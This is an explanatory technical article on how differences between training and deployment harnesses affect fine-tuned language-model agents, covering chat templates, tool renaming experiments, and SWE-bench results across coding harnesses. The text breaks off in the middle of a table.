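# Keeping Training and Deployment Inputs Consistent for Fine-Tuned Agents

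## What does a fine-tuned agent read, and where can training and deployment differ?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. Each call might run a command, change a file or click a button, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. Developers often adapt a general model to this work by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, usually recordings of earlier attempts at similar tasks. The fine-tuned model then runs inside software that turns everything that has happened so far into a single input. If that software builds the input differently from the software that produced the training examples, the model can fail at a task it could otherwise do.

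### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the result to the model. The model writes either a final answer to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the previous input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

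The history is the messages, tool calls and results up to a given point, and a trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Codex resends the whole history at every step, so anything the harness drops or rewords is missing or changed when the model makes its next decision. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text for their own use before or between actions, and the harness may keep it in the history or discard it. When the input grows too long, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a short summary.

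Developers train on trajectories in two main ways. In trajectory fine-tuning they collect recordings, often from a stronger model, and train their own model to reproduce the actions in them. A recording also contains the user's words and the tool results, which the model should read but not learn to write. A loss mask separates the two. It gives each token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes) a value m of 1 if the model should learn to produce it and 0 if not, and training minimises

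L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and xₜ for the token at position t. The masked tokens drop out of the sum, but they remain in the condition to the right of the bar. The model therefore learns to act given tool results in a particular layout, even though it never learns to write that layout.

The other way is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks itself, and the training algorithm adjusts θ to raise the expected reward. Each attempt is called a rollout. Training data is on-policy only if the model generated it itself, which excludes recordings from another model or a person.

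### From messages to tokens

A model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, each an integer that points into a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core concepts"), the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives their vocabulary size as 151,646. The word "tokenization" takes two tokens, "token" and "ization". A few entries are control tokens, which mark structure instead of representing ordinary text. One opens a speaker's turn, and another closes it.

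A chat template is the set of rules that turns a list of messages into one string, including control markers. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens. Rendering here means both steps. Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives the example of two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B that mark the user's turn with different symbols. According to the manual, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong symbols.

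When a user asks a coding agent which files a folder contains, the agent might reason that it should look, call a shell tool with `ls`, and get back two names, file1.txt and file2.txt. The harness stores this exchange as a user message, an assistant message with the reasoning and a structured tool call, and a tool message with the two names. Alongside these messages, it keeps the tool schema, which gives the names, parameters and call format of the available tools.

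The template for Qwen3, a family of open models, first writes a system turn containing the tool definitions in JSON and an instruction to write each call as a JSON object between two tags. The user's request follows in its own turn. The assistant's turn holds the reasoning between a pair of thinking tags, and then the call, `{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`. Qwen3 has no separate kind of turn for tools, so the template puts the file names returned by `ls` in a user turn, between tags that mark a tool response. Finally, it opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without the marker that opens this turn, according to Hugging Face, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The tokenizer converts each turn marker into a single control token and the English text into roughly one token for every three or four characters.

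The same events could also pass through a second harness. OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, includes a converter that turns structured tool calls into plain text and back, for models without their own tool-call format. In the converter's source code, *fn call converter*, the shell tool has a different name and the result has a different wrapper. If the converted messages then pass through the Qwen3 template, the two inputs compare as follows.

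| Part of the history | First harness | Second harness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer | JSON definitions in the system turn | Instructions in plain text, with a worked example of a different task |
| Reasoning before the call | Kept, between thinking tags | Absent |
| The call | JSON object; tool `bash`, argument `cmd` | Tagged text; tool `execute_bash`, parameter `command` |
| Role of the result in the message list | Tool | User |
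| Text of the result | The two file names between response tags | A header announcing the execution result of `execute_bash`, the two file names, then a shell prompt |

The reasoning disappears because the role changes, an unintended result of combining two reasonable conventions. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the template searches backwards through the messages for the latest user turn that does not belong to a tool call. Reasoning from before that turn is removed, according to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a guide to token handling in an open-source RL framework. The first harness labels the file names as a tool result, so the search skips them and the reasoning stays. The second harness delivers them as an ordinary user message, which counts as the latest user turn, so the template deletes the reasoning that led to the call.

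### Format mismatch and history shift

Write h for the history and f for the rendering. The model sees only

x = f(h).

Here h should record what happened (for example, the agent asked for a listing and received two names), and f should cover everything about how the input presents it, including tool names. Suppose training histories come from a distribution P and are rendered by f, while deployment histories come from P′ and are rendered by f′. In a format mismatch, f′ differs from f, so the same history gives a different input. In a history shift, P′ differs from P, so the agent meets histories that were rare or absent in its training data, however they are rendered.

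Either can occur without the other. Running the recorded training histories through the second harness above produces only a format mismatch, because the events stay the same while every input looks different. Conversely, suppose the recordings all come from a strong agent that never mistyped a path. If the deployed agent mistypes one, the harness returns the error in exactly the layout used in training, but no training example shows an agent recovering from this mistake.

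Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, created both cases in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. They varied the format by rewriting the tool schema while keeping the chores the same. The call to move to a drawer is `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` in the base version, `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` after a renaming, and `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` after thirteen tools are merged into five. A call in an outdated format only returns a format error. They varied the histories by changing the chores under the same schema, so an agent trained on tasks like putting a plate on a table, which takes four sub-goals, might have to put two pencils in a drawer, which takes eight.

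Differences in format and history are easy to separate for a single input, but much less so for a whole task. Once a format mismatch changes one action, the results change too, and the agent continues from a different history. Moving a model between real harnesses usually changes both format and history from the start. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares four harnesses for coding agents. In two of them, Claude Code and OpenCode, the agent is expected to produce a plan before it touches any code. A third, mini-swe-agent, is about a hundred lines long and provides only a shell. Having to plan first gives the agent a different history even if the format is the same, so a drop in score after switching harnesses doesn't by itself measure the effect of the format.

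The way the model's text is converted into actions must also match between training and deployment. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) defines the agent as a model applied to harness(o), where o is the raw observation, together with the set of actions the harness accepts. On this account, the harness fixes both the inputs the model receives and the grammar of what it may write, so training through a different harness produces, in practice, a different agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes a case where only the conversion to actions fails. The model has learned to write its calls in one XML layout, but the server's parser expects another, so the server cannot turn any of the model's sensible-looking calls into actions.

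### Where the rendering can differ

The function f is a chain of steps, and often no single team controls all of them. In Codex, the harness supplies the instructions and tool definitions, while OpenAI's server adds a system message and sets the order of these parts in the prompt. Training and deployment can differ at eight layers.

1. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions at the start, along with whatever the harness adds to them. Codex inserts one message about which folders the agent may write to and another with the current folder and the user's shell. Some differences are deliberate: *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gives the model written guidance on some training tasks and removes it at deployment.

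2. The tool schema: names, parameters, descriptions, and even their order. An early version of Codex listed tools from external servers in an inconsistent order. Bolin treats this as a problem of cost, because a changed prompt defeats the reuse of earlier computation, but it also means that an unchanged set of tools could yield different inputs.

3. Message roles. One harness returns terminal output as a tool message. Another, Terminus-2, returns it as a user message, and some harnesses also insert complaints such as "Parse failed" in the user's name.

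4. Retained reasoning. The same template can give two answers here, depending on when it runs. During a live conversation Qwen3's template keeps the reasoning that follows the latest request. If a developer renders the finished conversation once, to make a training example, the template drops the reasoning from all but the last request. The model then learns its earlier actions without thoughts that it will have in front of it when deployed.

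5. Truncation and summaries. Codex compacts the history automatically once it passes a set number of tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, point out that production harnesses also insert blocks of stored memory and recover from tool errors in ways that the simplified loops common in RL training leave out.

6. Whitespace and punctuation. A model may write a call with no space after the colons. If the harness parses the call and writes it out again, LMSYS notes, the spaces appear, and the model's own words come back to it altered.

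7. Token boundaries. The same string can reach the model as different tokens if software converts tokens to text and back. Running the template and the tokenizer as separate steps can also duplicate the marker that opens the sequence.

8. Image size, for agents that read screens. The harness may scale a screenshot before passing it on, and a model that learned to click at pixel positions in one size will find the same button at other positions in another.

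Some of these layers are harder to inspect than others. A message log shows tool names and roles. It also still contains any reasoning that the template removes, so the removal is visible only in the rendered string. Token boundaries are visible only in the list of token IDs. Two identical logs can therefore correspond to different model inputs. Some differences also affect the input only on certain tasks. If two harnesses differ only in how they handle compaction, they produce identical inputs on every task too short to trigger it, so a quick test won't reveal the difference.

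### Training-serving skew

Engineers knew about this problem well before language models. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, calls it training-serving skew and defines it as a difference between a model's performance in training and its performance when it serves users. The guide lists three causes: the two pipelines handle data differently, the data change between training and serving, or the model and the algorithm around it form a feedback loop. The first corresponds to format mismatch and the second to history shift. In one example, a model looks up the number of comments on a document. That number changes between training and serving, so the model's prediction for the same document changes too. Zinkevich recommends logging inputs at serving time and checking that the same model gives exactly the same result on the same example in training and serving.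 If it does not, the cause is probably an engineering error. An agent usually samples its output at random, so the natural equivalent is to check whether its inputs f(h) and f′(h) are the same tokens.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), also from Google, explains why such differences are hard to contain. A trained model mixes its input signals, so changing one can alter how it uses all the others. The paper calls this the "changing anything changes everything" principle. Even an improvement can harm a model's predictions, as when someone silently corrects a badly calibrated signal that the model learned from. The paper also estimates that a mature system may be at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code" that moves data in and out. A harness is glue code in this sense, and a fine-tuned agent can depend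 on its quirks just as a model can depend on a badly calibrated signal.

Agents are more vulnerable to mismatches between training and deployment than the systems these engineers had in mind. Each of an agent's outputs becomes part of its next input within the same task, whereas the feedback loop in a ranking or advertising system typically runs through users and later retraining. LMSYS gives 30 to 50 rounds as typical for repairing real software. A small difference in layout can change an action, which then changes the history the agent reads, and errors may compound. The people who choose the deployment harness also often didn't train the model. Thangarajah and colleagues found that the main open datasets for training coding agents came almost exclusively from OpenHands, whereas users pick a harness for its cost, licence, speed or handling of private data.

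*SERA* (2026) describes an open coding model of the same name, trained on the tool formats of one harness, SWE-agent. The model's developers wrote a translation layer so that it could also run inside Claude Code. They found that tool results had to match the training format down to whitespace and the layout of directory listings. *SERA* (2026) reports that when these details differed, the model could get stuck in a loop, repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly.

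## Why does an agent learn the format along with the task?

The SERA model that kept rechecking a correct edit had learned both how to repair code and how a directory listing should look. Nothing in trajectory fine-tuning separates the two. If every trajectory has the same tools under the same names, a model can lower its training loss by learning what the tools do or by learning which strings usually come next. Its score on the original interface may be the same either way.

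### Two rules, one loss

An agent that shops on a website might have two actions, `search` and `click`, each listed in its prompt with a description. In the recordings used for training, the agent always writes `click` on product pages. Two rules fit these recordings. The agent could find the action described as selecting something on the page and write its name, or it could write `click` on every product page. If the prompt never uses a different name for the action, both rules can give the same probability to every recorded token, so the training loss is identical. An example that called the action `press` would distinguish the rules, because an agent following the second would still write `click` and incur a large loss.

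Many language models can read a tool list before any fine-tuning, but training can still make them rely on it less, because the loss falls whenever the recorded string becomes more likely. If a model reads the list correctly and gives `click` a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Raising the probability to 0.999 cuts the loss to about 0.001, and training can do this by making `click` more likely on every product page, regardless of which tools are listed.

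Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a Qwen model to write its moves as "up", "down", "left" and "right", then changed the prompt so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down, and so on. Its success rate fell from 0.98 to 0. In a "fake" environment, where the prompt specified the numbers but the game accepted only the old words, the success rate rose back to 0.93. So the model could still solve the puzzle, but it kept answering with the old words. A Llama model showed the same pattern, with success rates of 0.92, 0 and 0.90.

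Lin and colleagues argue that the model learns to map the parts of the prompt that vary, such as the positions of the boxes, to an answer, and to ignore the parts that never vary, such as the instructions about what to write. Their second task, an arithmetic card game, gave less clear results. Llama kept using the card values from training, but Qwen scored 0.61 on the original rules, about 0.24 on new ones and 0.01 in the fake environment. Sticking to the old rule can't explain most of Qwen's failures there.

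The problem also occurs in fine-tuned models that aren't agents. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) calls it format specialization. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on a task with true-or-false answers, a model answered "True" or "False" to more than 99 percent of requests for an English-to-German translation. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that, in its setting of path-finding on graphs, supervised training makes a model memorise how often a target, a current position and a next step occur together. The model therefore misses routes that it could only find by combining several examples.

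A fine-tuned model may not need the tool list. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that learned to plan tool use with no tool descriptions in its prompt. It scored 0.635 on AT-F1, a measure of plan quality, while the original model scored 0.47 with full descriptions and 0 without them. The developers wanted this because it cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. But a model that can act without reading the list may also keep acting the same way when the list changes.

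### Renaming an agent's actions

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in agents. Their protocol, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), renames an environment's actions but keeps the tasks, the descriptions and what each action does. A wrapper substitutes the new names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back to the original names for the environment. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error.

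PIPE has two variants. One uses synonyms, such as `press` for `click`, which several reviewers checked for equivalence. The other uses meaningless symbols such as `z1` and `z2`, so the agent has to rely on the descriptions. Writing s₀ for the score on the original interface, s₁ for synonyms and s₂ for symbols, Gu and colleagues report the gap

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀.

A negative value is a loss. (Their formal definition, earlier in the paper, subtracts the other way round.)

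Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. These include household chores, online shopping, database queries, science experiments and word games. On AgentBench, the fine-tuned agents were AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models trained on AgentBench trajectories, and Agent-FLAN, whose training data also came from AgentBench. For AgentGym, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models themselves. They also tested three OpenAI models, which they count as untrained because nobody had fine-tuned those models on these trajectories for the study.

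The largest losses came on AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

AgentLM-14B scores higher than GPT-3.5 on the original interface, but its score drops almost to zero when two action names change. GPT-3.5 does slightly better with the new names.

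The recorded failures look much like the Sokoban result. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, an agent looking for a men's dress shirt wrote `click[delft]`. The environment returned an error saying that `click` was invalid and that the agent should use `press`, but the agent then wrote `click[xx-large]`. In ALFWorld, a game of household chores, another agent wrote `go to desk 1`, received the same kind of correction, and then wrote `go to drawer 1`. Some failures went beyond a wrong action name. On a database task about Olympic medals, an agent skipped the query and gave the column heading "Total" as its answer, then invented further questions from the user and answered them.

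Gu and colleagues counted how often agents used the old names. In SciWorld, a text game of science experiments, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B used them about 13 times per task when synonyms replaced them and 14 times when symbols did. Before fine-tuning, the averages were 0.15 and 0.01. But some old habits predate this fine-tuning. In SQLGym, where an agent's only action is to write a database query in a labelled code block, GPT-4o-mini used the old label, `sql`, about once per task. The label is a common convention that the model probably learned long before the test.

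### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning?

Scores can fall after a renaming because the fine-tuned agent sticks to the old name or because the new name makes the task harder for any model. The second reason matters here, since GPT-5-mini scored 34.2 on AgentBench's WebShop with synonyms, close to its original 36.2, but only 1.25 with symbols. AgentLM's failure with symbols on the same tasks therefore isn't clean evidence of a habit from fine-tuning. The synonym scores are better evidence, because all three OpenAI models coped with them.

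Names also carry useful information outside agent tasks. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that hiding one function name lowered the pass rate of general-purpose models on coding problems by 10 to 21 points, more than deleting tens of tokens from the prompt did.

The best control is the same model before fine-tuning, tested on the same renamed interface. The AgentBench results lack this control because they compare AgentLM with OpenAI's models, not with the original Llama 2. The AgentGym results include it, with the following scores for Qwen3-14B before and after fine-tuning.

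| AgentGym environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50.5 → 55 | 49 → 44 | 45 → 36 |
| SciWorld | 54.6 → 81.2 | 51.2 → 65.5 | 50.3 → 54.5 |
| WebShop | 9.6 → 88.9 | 9.4 → 84.0 | 9.7 → 81.8 |

In SciWorld, fine-tuning added 26.6 points with the original names, 14.3 with synonyms and 4.2 with symbols. Some of the improvement remained after the renaming, but much of it depended on the names. In WebShop, nearly all of the improvement remained. The fine-tuned model ended up below its untrained version only in ALFWorld. Across AgentGym, fine-tuned models often stayed above their untrained versions after a renaming. Gu and colleagues conclude that trajectory fine-tuning teaches agents what the tools do but also makes them depend on how the tools look.

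AgentLM lost nearly all of its score on one version of WebShop, while Qwen3-14B lost 5 to 7 points on the other. The base models differ, and AgentLM's training set has 351 WebShop trajectories, compared with 3,930 in the AgentGym set. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

Small samples limit some of the other comparisons. AgentGym's Movie and Weather environments have 20 tasks each, and MAZE and Wordle have 25 each, so a single task moves the score by 4 or 5 points. Gu and colleagues list 50 tasks for AgentBench's ALFWorld but also report scores of 45 percent, which are impossible with one pass over 50 tasks but would fit 20. With 20 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 11 points, so a change of 10 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

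AgentGym's ALFWorld has 200 tasks. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, Qwen3-14B's fall from 55 to 36 is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that fine-tuning left the model worse than before is weaker, because the 5-point deficit with synonyms is about one standard error and the 9-point deficit with symbols is a little under two.

Agent-FLAN's scores often fell less than AgentLM's, possibly because its developers designed its training data to separate following a format from general reasoning. Gu and colleagues call this link a correlation because they did not vary the design themselves. Agent-FLAN's scores also had little room to fall in some environments, since they were originally 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on KnowledgeGraph. On WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 and 0.

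*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* makes a more cautious claim in its abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning than in its February 2026 preprint. The preprint says that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" the use of interface shortcuts. The later abstract says only that it "can amplify" reliance on training-time forms, with sharp losses "in several environments". The scores support the later wording better.

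### Measuring the preference for old names

A score shows that an agent failed, but not which name it would have chosen. Gu and colleagues therefore offered agents both names for every action at once, with identical effects, and counted the calls. For task k out of K, let n_ori be the number of calls with the original name and n_syn the number with the synonym. Interface Reliance is

IR = exp[ (1/K) Σₖ log( (n_ori⁽ᵏ⁾ + α) / (n_syn⁽ᵏ⁾ + α) ) ].

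The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference on average, and an IR of 3 means the agent uses the original name about three times as often as the synonym. They ran each test twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, and averaged the results to cancel any effect of order.

Suppose an agent uses the synonym once and never the original name in one task, and uses the original name 20 times and never the synonym in another. With α = 1, the two ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost entirely because of the longer task. IR instead takes the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21) ≈ 3.2, which limits the influence of one long task. Gu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so long tasks often produce extreme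 ratios.

In SciWorld, the four fine-tuned models had IRs between 2.65 and 7.69, while the untrained models had IRs between 0.22 and 1.08. The highest value, 15.5, came from the mid-sized AgentLM on AgentBench's ALFWorld. There, PIPE changes only the labels THOUGHT and ACTION, which mark the parts of the agent's reply, and leaves the names of household actions unchanged. The high IR therefore shows a strong reliance on the reply's layout rather than on tool names.

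A low IR doesn't guarantee that an agent can work without the original names. On AgentBench's WebShop, the same AgentLM model had an IR of 1.00, even though its score collapsed when the original names were no longer valid. IR is also 1 if an agent uses neither name, or if opposite preferences on different tasks cancel out. A high IR doesn't always come from trajectory fine-tuning, either. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 in the shell-command environment, compared with 1.38 for the mid-sized AgentLM. One of the original names there is `bash`, which is already the common name for a shell.

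The effect is barely visible in some environments. In SQLGym, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 16, 17 and 16 on the three interfaces. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what tools do when they have few tools and plenty of examples, but rely on memorised strings when they have many tools and less data for each. SQLGym has one action and 3,000 training trajectories, while SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 trajectories, and ALFWorld has 13 actions and 2,420 trajectories. SQLGym tasks also take a single step, so a format mistake can't affect later steps.

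The explanation doesn't fit every case. AgentBench's WebShop has only two actions, yet AgentLM's score there collapsed. AgentGym's Weather environment has 19 actions and just 311 trajectories, and the fine-tuned models almost never used the old names. But Weather has only 20 test tasks, so any interpretation of that result is uncertain.

### When the dependence develops

Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B over eight passes through AgentBench trajectories. On the database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered the scores with new ones and increased IR. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. On the shell tasks, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly when the new names were symbols. In SciWorld, the gap between original and renamed interfaces lasted through all eight passes for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B. A developer who tracks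 only the score with the original names could therefore stop training when the agent is unusually sensitive to renaming, but training longer doesn't reliably fix this.

A separate experiment on tool use found a similar early peak. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up places, phone numbers and prices with 12 tools. In one test, they kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid using it. This change lowered the model's score by 29.8 points before fine-tuning, 67.7 after 200 training steps and 50.4 after 800. Lv and colleagues describe robustness as declining with training, but on this test most of the decline had occurred by the first checkpoint. The 29.8-point loss before fine-tuning also shows that a misleading name causes difficulty even without fine-tuning.

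Some format changes do more harm than others. The same models performed well when Lv and colleagues renamed the field for a tool's parameters from `arguments` to `args`, or returned results as a table instead of JSON, but performed poorly when a tool's name no longer matched its function.

If the dependence develops so early, fine-tuning may be changing which abilities the model uses without erasing the others. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes format specialization as a rapid form of forgetting that may leave deeper knowledge intact. This is compatible with *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which found that researchers can sometimes read the right tool from a base model's internal state even when the model rarely writes the correct call. Researchers don't yet know which stage of training builds the mechanism for choosing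 tools.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argued that whether a model learns the format along with the task depends on the training method. In one of their tasks, street navigation from text descriptions, the model was trained with compass directions such as "north" and "west" and tested with "left", "right" and similar terms. The starting model chose the right step 80.8 percent of the time on the new version. Further supervised training lowered its accuracy to 1.3 percent, while RL from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, raised it to 91.8 percent.

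This test measures adaptation to a new rule as well as to a new vocabulary. "Left" depends on which way the agent faces and "west" doesn't, so the agent has to work out its answer differently. Chu and colleagues also found that RL failed in their card game without prior supervised training, because the base model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. But after too much supervised training, RL couldn't stop the model from applying the training rule.

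RL on a fixed interface doesn't remove the ambiguity either. An agent that reads the tool list and an agent that always writes `click` earn the same reward if `click` is always correct. RL may do less harm because it changes the model less. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which RL-tuned models stayed closer to the original model, and they tested the idea by adding a penalty to supervised training when the model moved too far from the original. The penalty improved robustness, but less than varying the prompts did.

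Lin and colleagues varied the prompts by replacing the four Sokoban moves with random words in each training example and stating their meanings in the prompt. The Qwen model's success with unseen names rose from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92, and its success in the fake environment fell to 0. Adding written reasoning to the varied examples raised success with unseen names to between 0.97 and 1. RL, after a short supervised warm-up, reached between 0.55 and 0.76. The comparison is limited because it covers two small games, RL reached only 0.43 with Llama even on the original version, and Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. But the supervised loss stayed the same, so the rise from 0 came from changing the data alone.

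Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later replied in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL typically uses many attempts at each question, whereas supervised training often uses one correct answer. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. When supervised training used as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 in total, it generalised about as well, and slightly better with a suitable mixture of data sources. This weakens the general claim that supervised training memorises, but it doesn't settle the question for formats because they didn't change any interfaces. In practice, many models go through both stages. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one case where bugs in a training framework explained some of the reported advantages of other methods over supervised training followed by RL.

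Lv and colleagues compared RL and supervised training on the same tool-use tasks. RL lost less accuracy when tool names were misleading or random, although it too became less robust as training went on. When they varied only the tool names and descriptions in 30 percent of the supervised examples, the accuracy loss on the trap test after 800 steps fell from 50.4 points to 14.9. Adding unexpected tool results and unsolvable tasks reduced it to 4.1. *Hammer* (2024) similarly replaces function and parameter names with random strings so that a model has to use the descriptions. How far the benefit of such variation extends to whole harnesses is a separate question.

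RL alone can also make a model depend strongly on format. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text games using one prompt layout, then tested them with the same information reordered, marked with XML-like tags, or written as ordinary prose. Two of the models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on a household game in the training layout, but did markedly worse in the other layouts. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the same situation in different layouts with those of different situations in the same layout, and found that the representations depended strongly on layout. When they added a training term that made representations of the same situation more similar across layouts, the models became more robust to new prompts.

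## How much does an agent lose when it is moved to another harness?

Moving an agent to another harness changes most layers of its input at once, and often the parser that reads its calls, whereas renaming its actions changes only one layer. Researchers have measured the effect mainly with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. The agent edits a project's code, and hidden tests check whether it has fixed the issue. Scores are percentages of issues fixed, so one point is five issues.

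### Four models in four harnesses

Thangarajah and colleagues ran four open coding models, each with 30 to 32 billion parameters, in OpenHands, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. They also tested the two general models that the coding models' developers had started from. SWE-Lego and Nebius's model were trained on OpenHands trajectories, and SERA on SWE-agent trajectories. Nex-N1 had the most varied training. According to *Nex-N1* (2025), the model's developers built more than 200 agent frameworks and environments and wrote the resulting trajectories in seven tool-call formats.

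| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Best minus worst | Worst as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 28% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 16% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 51% |
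| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 41% |

Nebius's model scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Varied training only partly protected Nex-N1 from such losses. It scored equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code, but about half as high in OpenCode and less than a third as high in mini-swe-agent.

The OpenHands column needs some caution because five of its six scores are published figures, not new runs. SERA's developers built their model for SWE-agent, so its 54.2 may not be an OpenHands score. Results can also differ a lot between setups that share a name. Thangarajah and colleagues measured 29.0 for the base Qwen3-32B in OpenHands, while Nex-N1's developers measured 12.9 for the same model in their own version of OpenHands, even though they allowed more steps. This 16-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between harnesses in the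 table.

### Low scores with different causes

An agent can score low in a new harness because it performs worse there or because it never starts the task. Thangarajah and colleagues found three kinds of failure.

In the most common kind of loss, the agent could still act in the new harness but fixed fewer issues. SWE-Lego's score, for example, fell from 52.6 to 44.2 when it was moved to Claude Code.

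SWE-Lego scored 8.4 in OpenCode for a different reason. The model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser couldn't read, so most of its trajectories contained no usable action. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how well SWE-Lego can repair code in OpenCode. Converting the calls to OpenCode's format might recover much of the loss without any training.

The third problem was context length, the number of tokens a model can handle at once. SERA and Nex-N1 had a limit of 32,768 tokens after fine-tuning, and Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000. If the input and output have to share the model's limit, reserving the full output leaves 768 tokens for the instructions, tools and history. Requests that would have worked in OpenHands failed in Claude Code. The researchers solved this with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model encodes positions so that it can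 take longer inputs. The table shows the scores after this fix, without which both models would have looked incapable of working in Claude Code.

A single wrong string can have the same effect as a broken parser. When the developers of Nex-N1 compared several models on 100 of the benchmark's tasks, MiniMax-M2 scored 64.5 in Claude Code and 0 in OpenHands. In OpenHands, it kept looking for the code in `/workspace`, although its instructions named `/testbed`. The error resembles that of the shopping agents that kept writing `click` after it was renamed, but nobody traced MiniMax-M2's error to its training data.

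### Does fine-tuning cause the spread?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to a change of harness, because the base models vary less across harnesses than the models fine-tuned from them. The base models do vary less in points, with ranges of 13.6 and 21.0 for the two base models and between 27.8 and 44.2 for the fine-tuned ones.

But Qwen3-32B never scores above 29, so it can't lose 30 points. As a share of their best scores, fine-tuned models don't consistently lose more than their base models. Qwen3-32B keeps only 28 percent of its best score in its worst harness. Of the three models fine-tuned from it, SERA keeps 49 percent, Nex-N1 31 percent and SWE-Lego 16 percent, though SWE-Lego would keep 71 percent without the parser failure in OpenCode. Nebius's model does lose a larger share than its base model, as the argument predicts, keeping 41 percent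 against 51 percent. The study's abstract states that untrained base models "do not show this divergence", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-32B's fall from 29.0 to 8.0.

It helps to look at what fine-tuning added in each harness.

| Gain over the base model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
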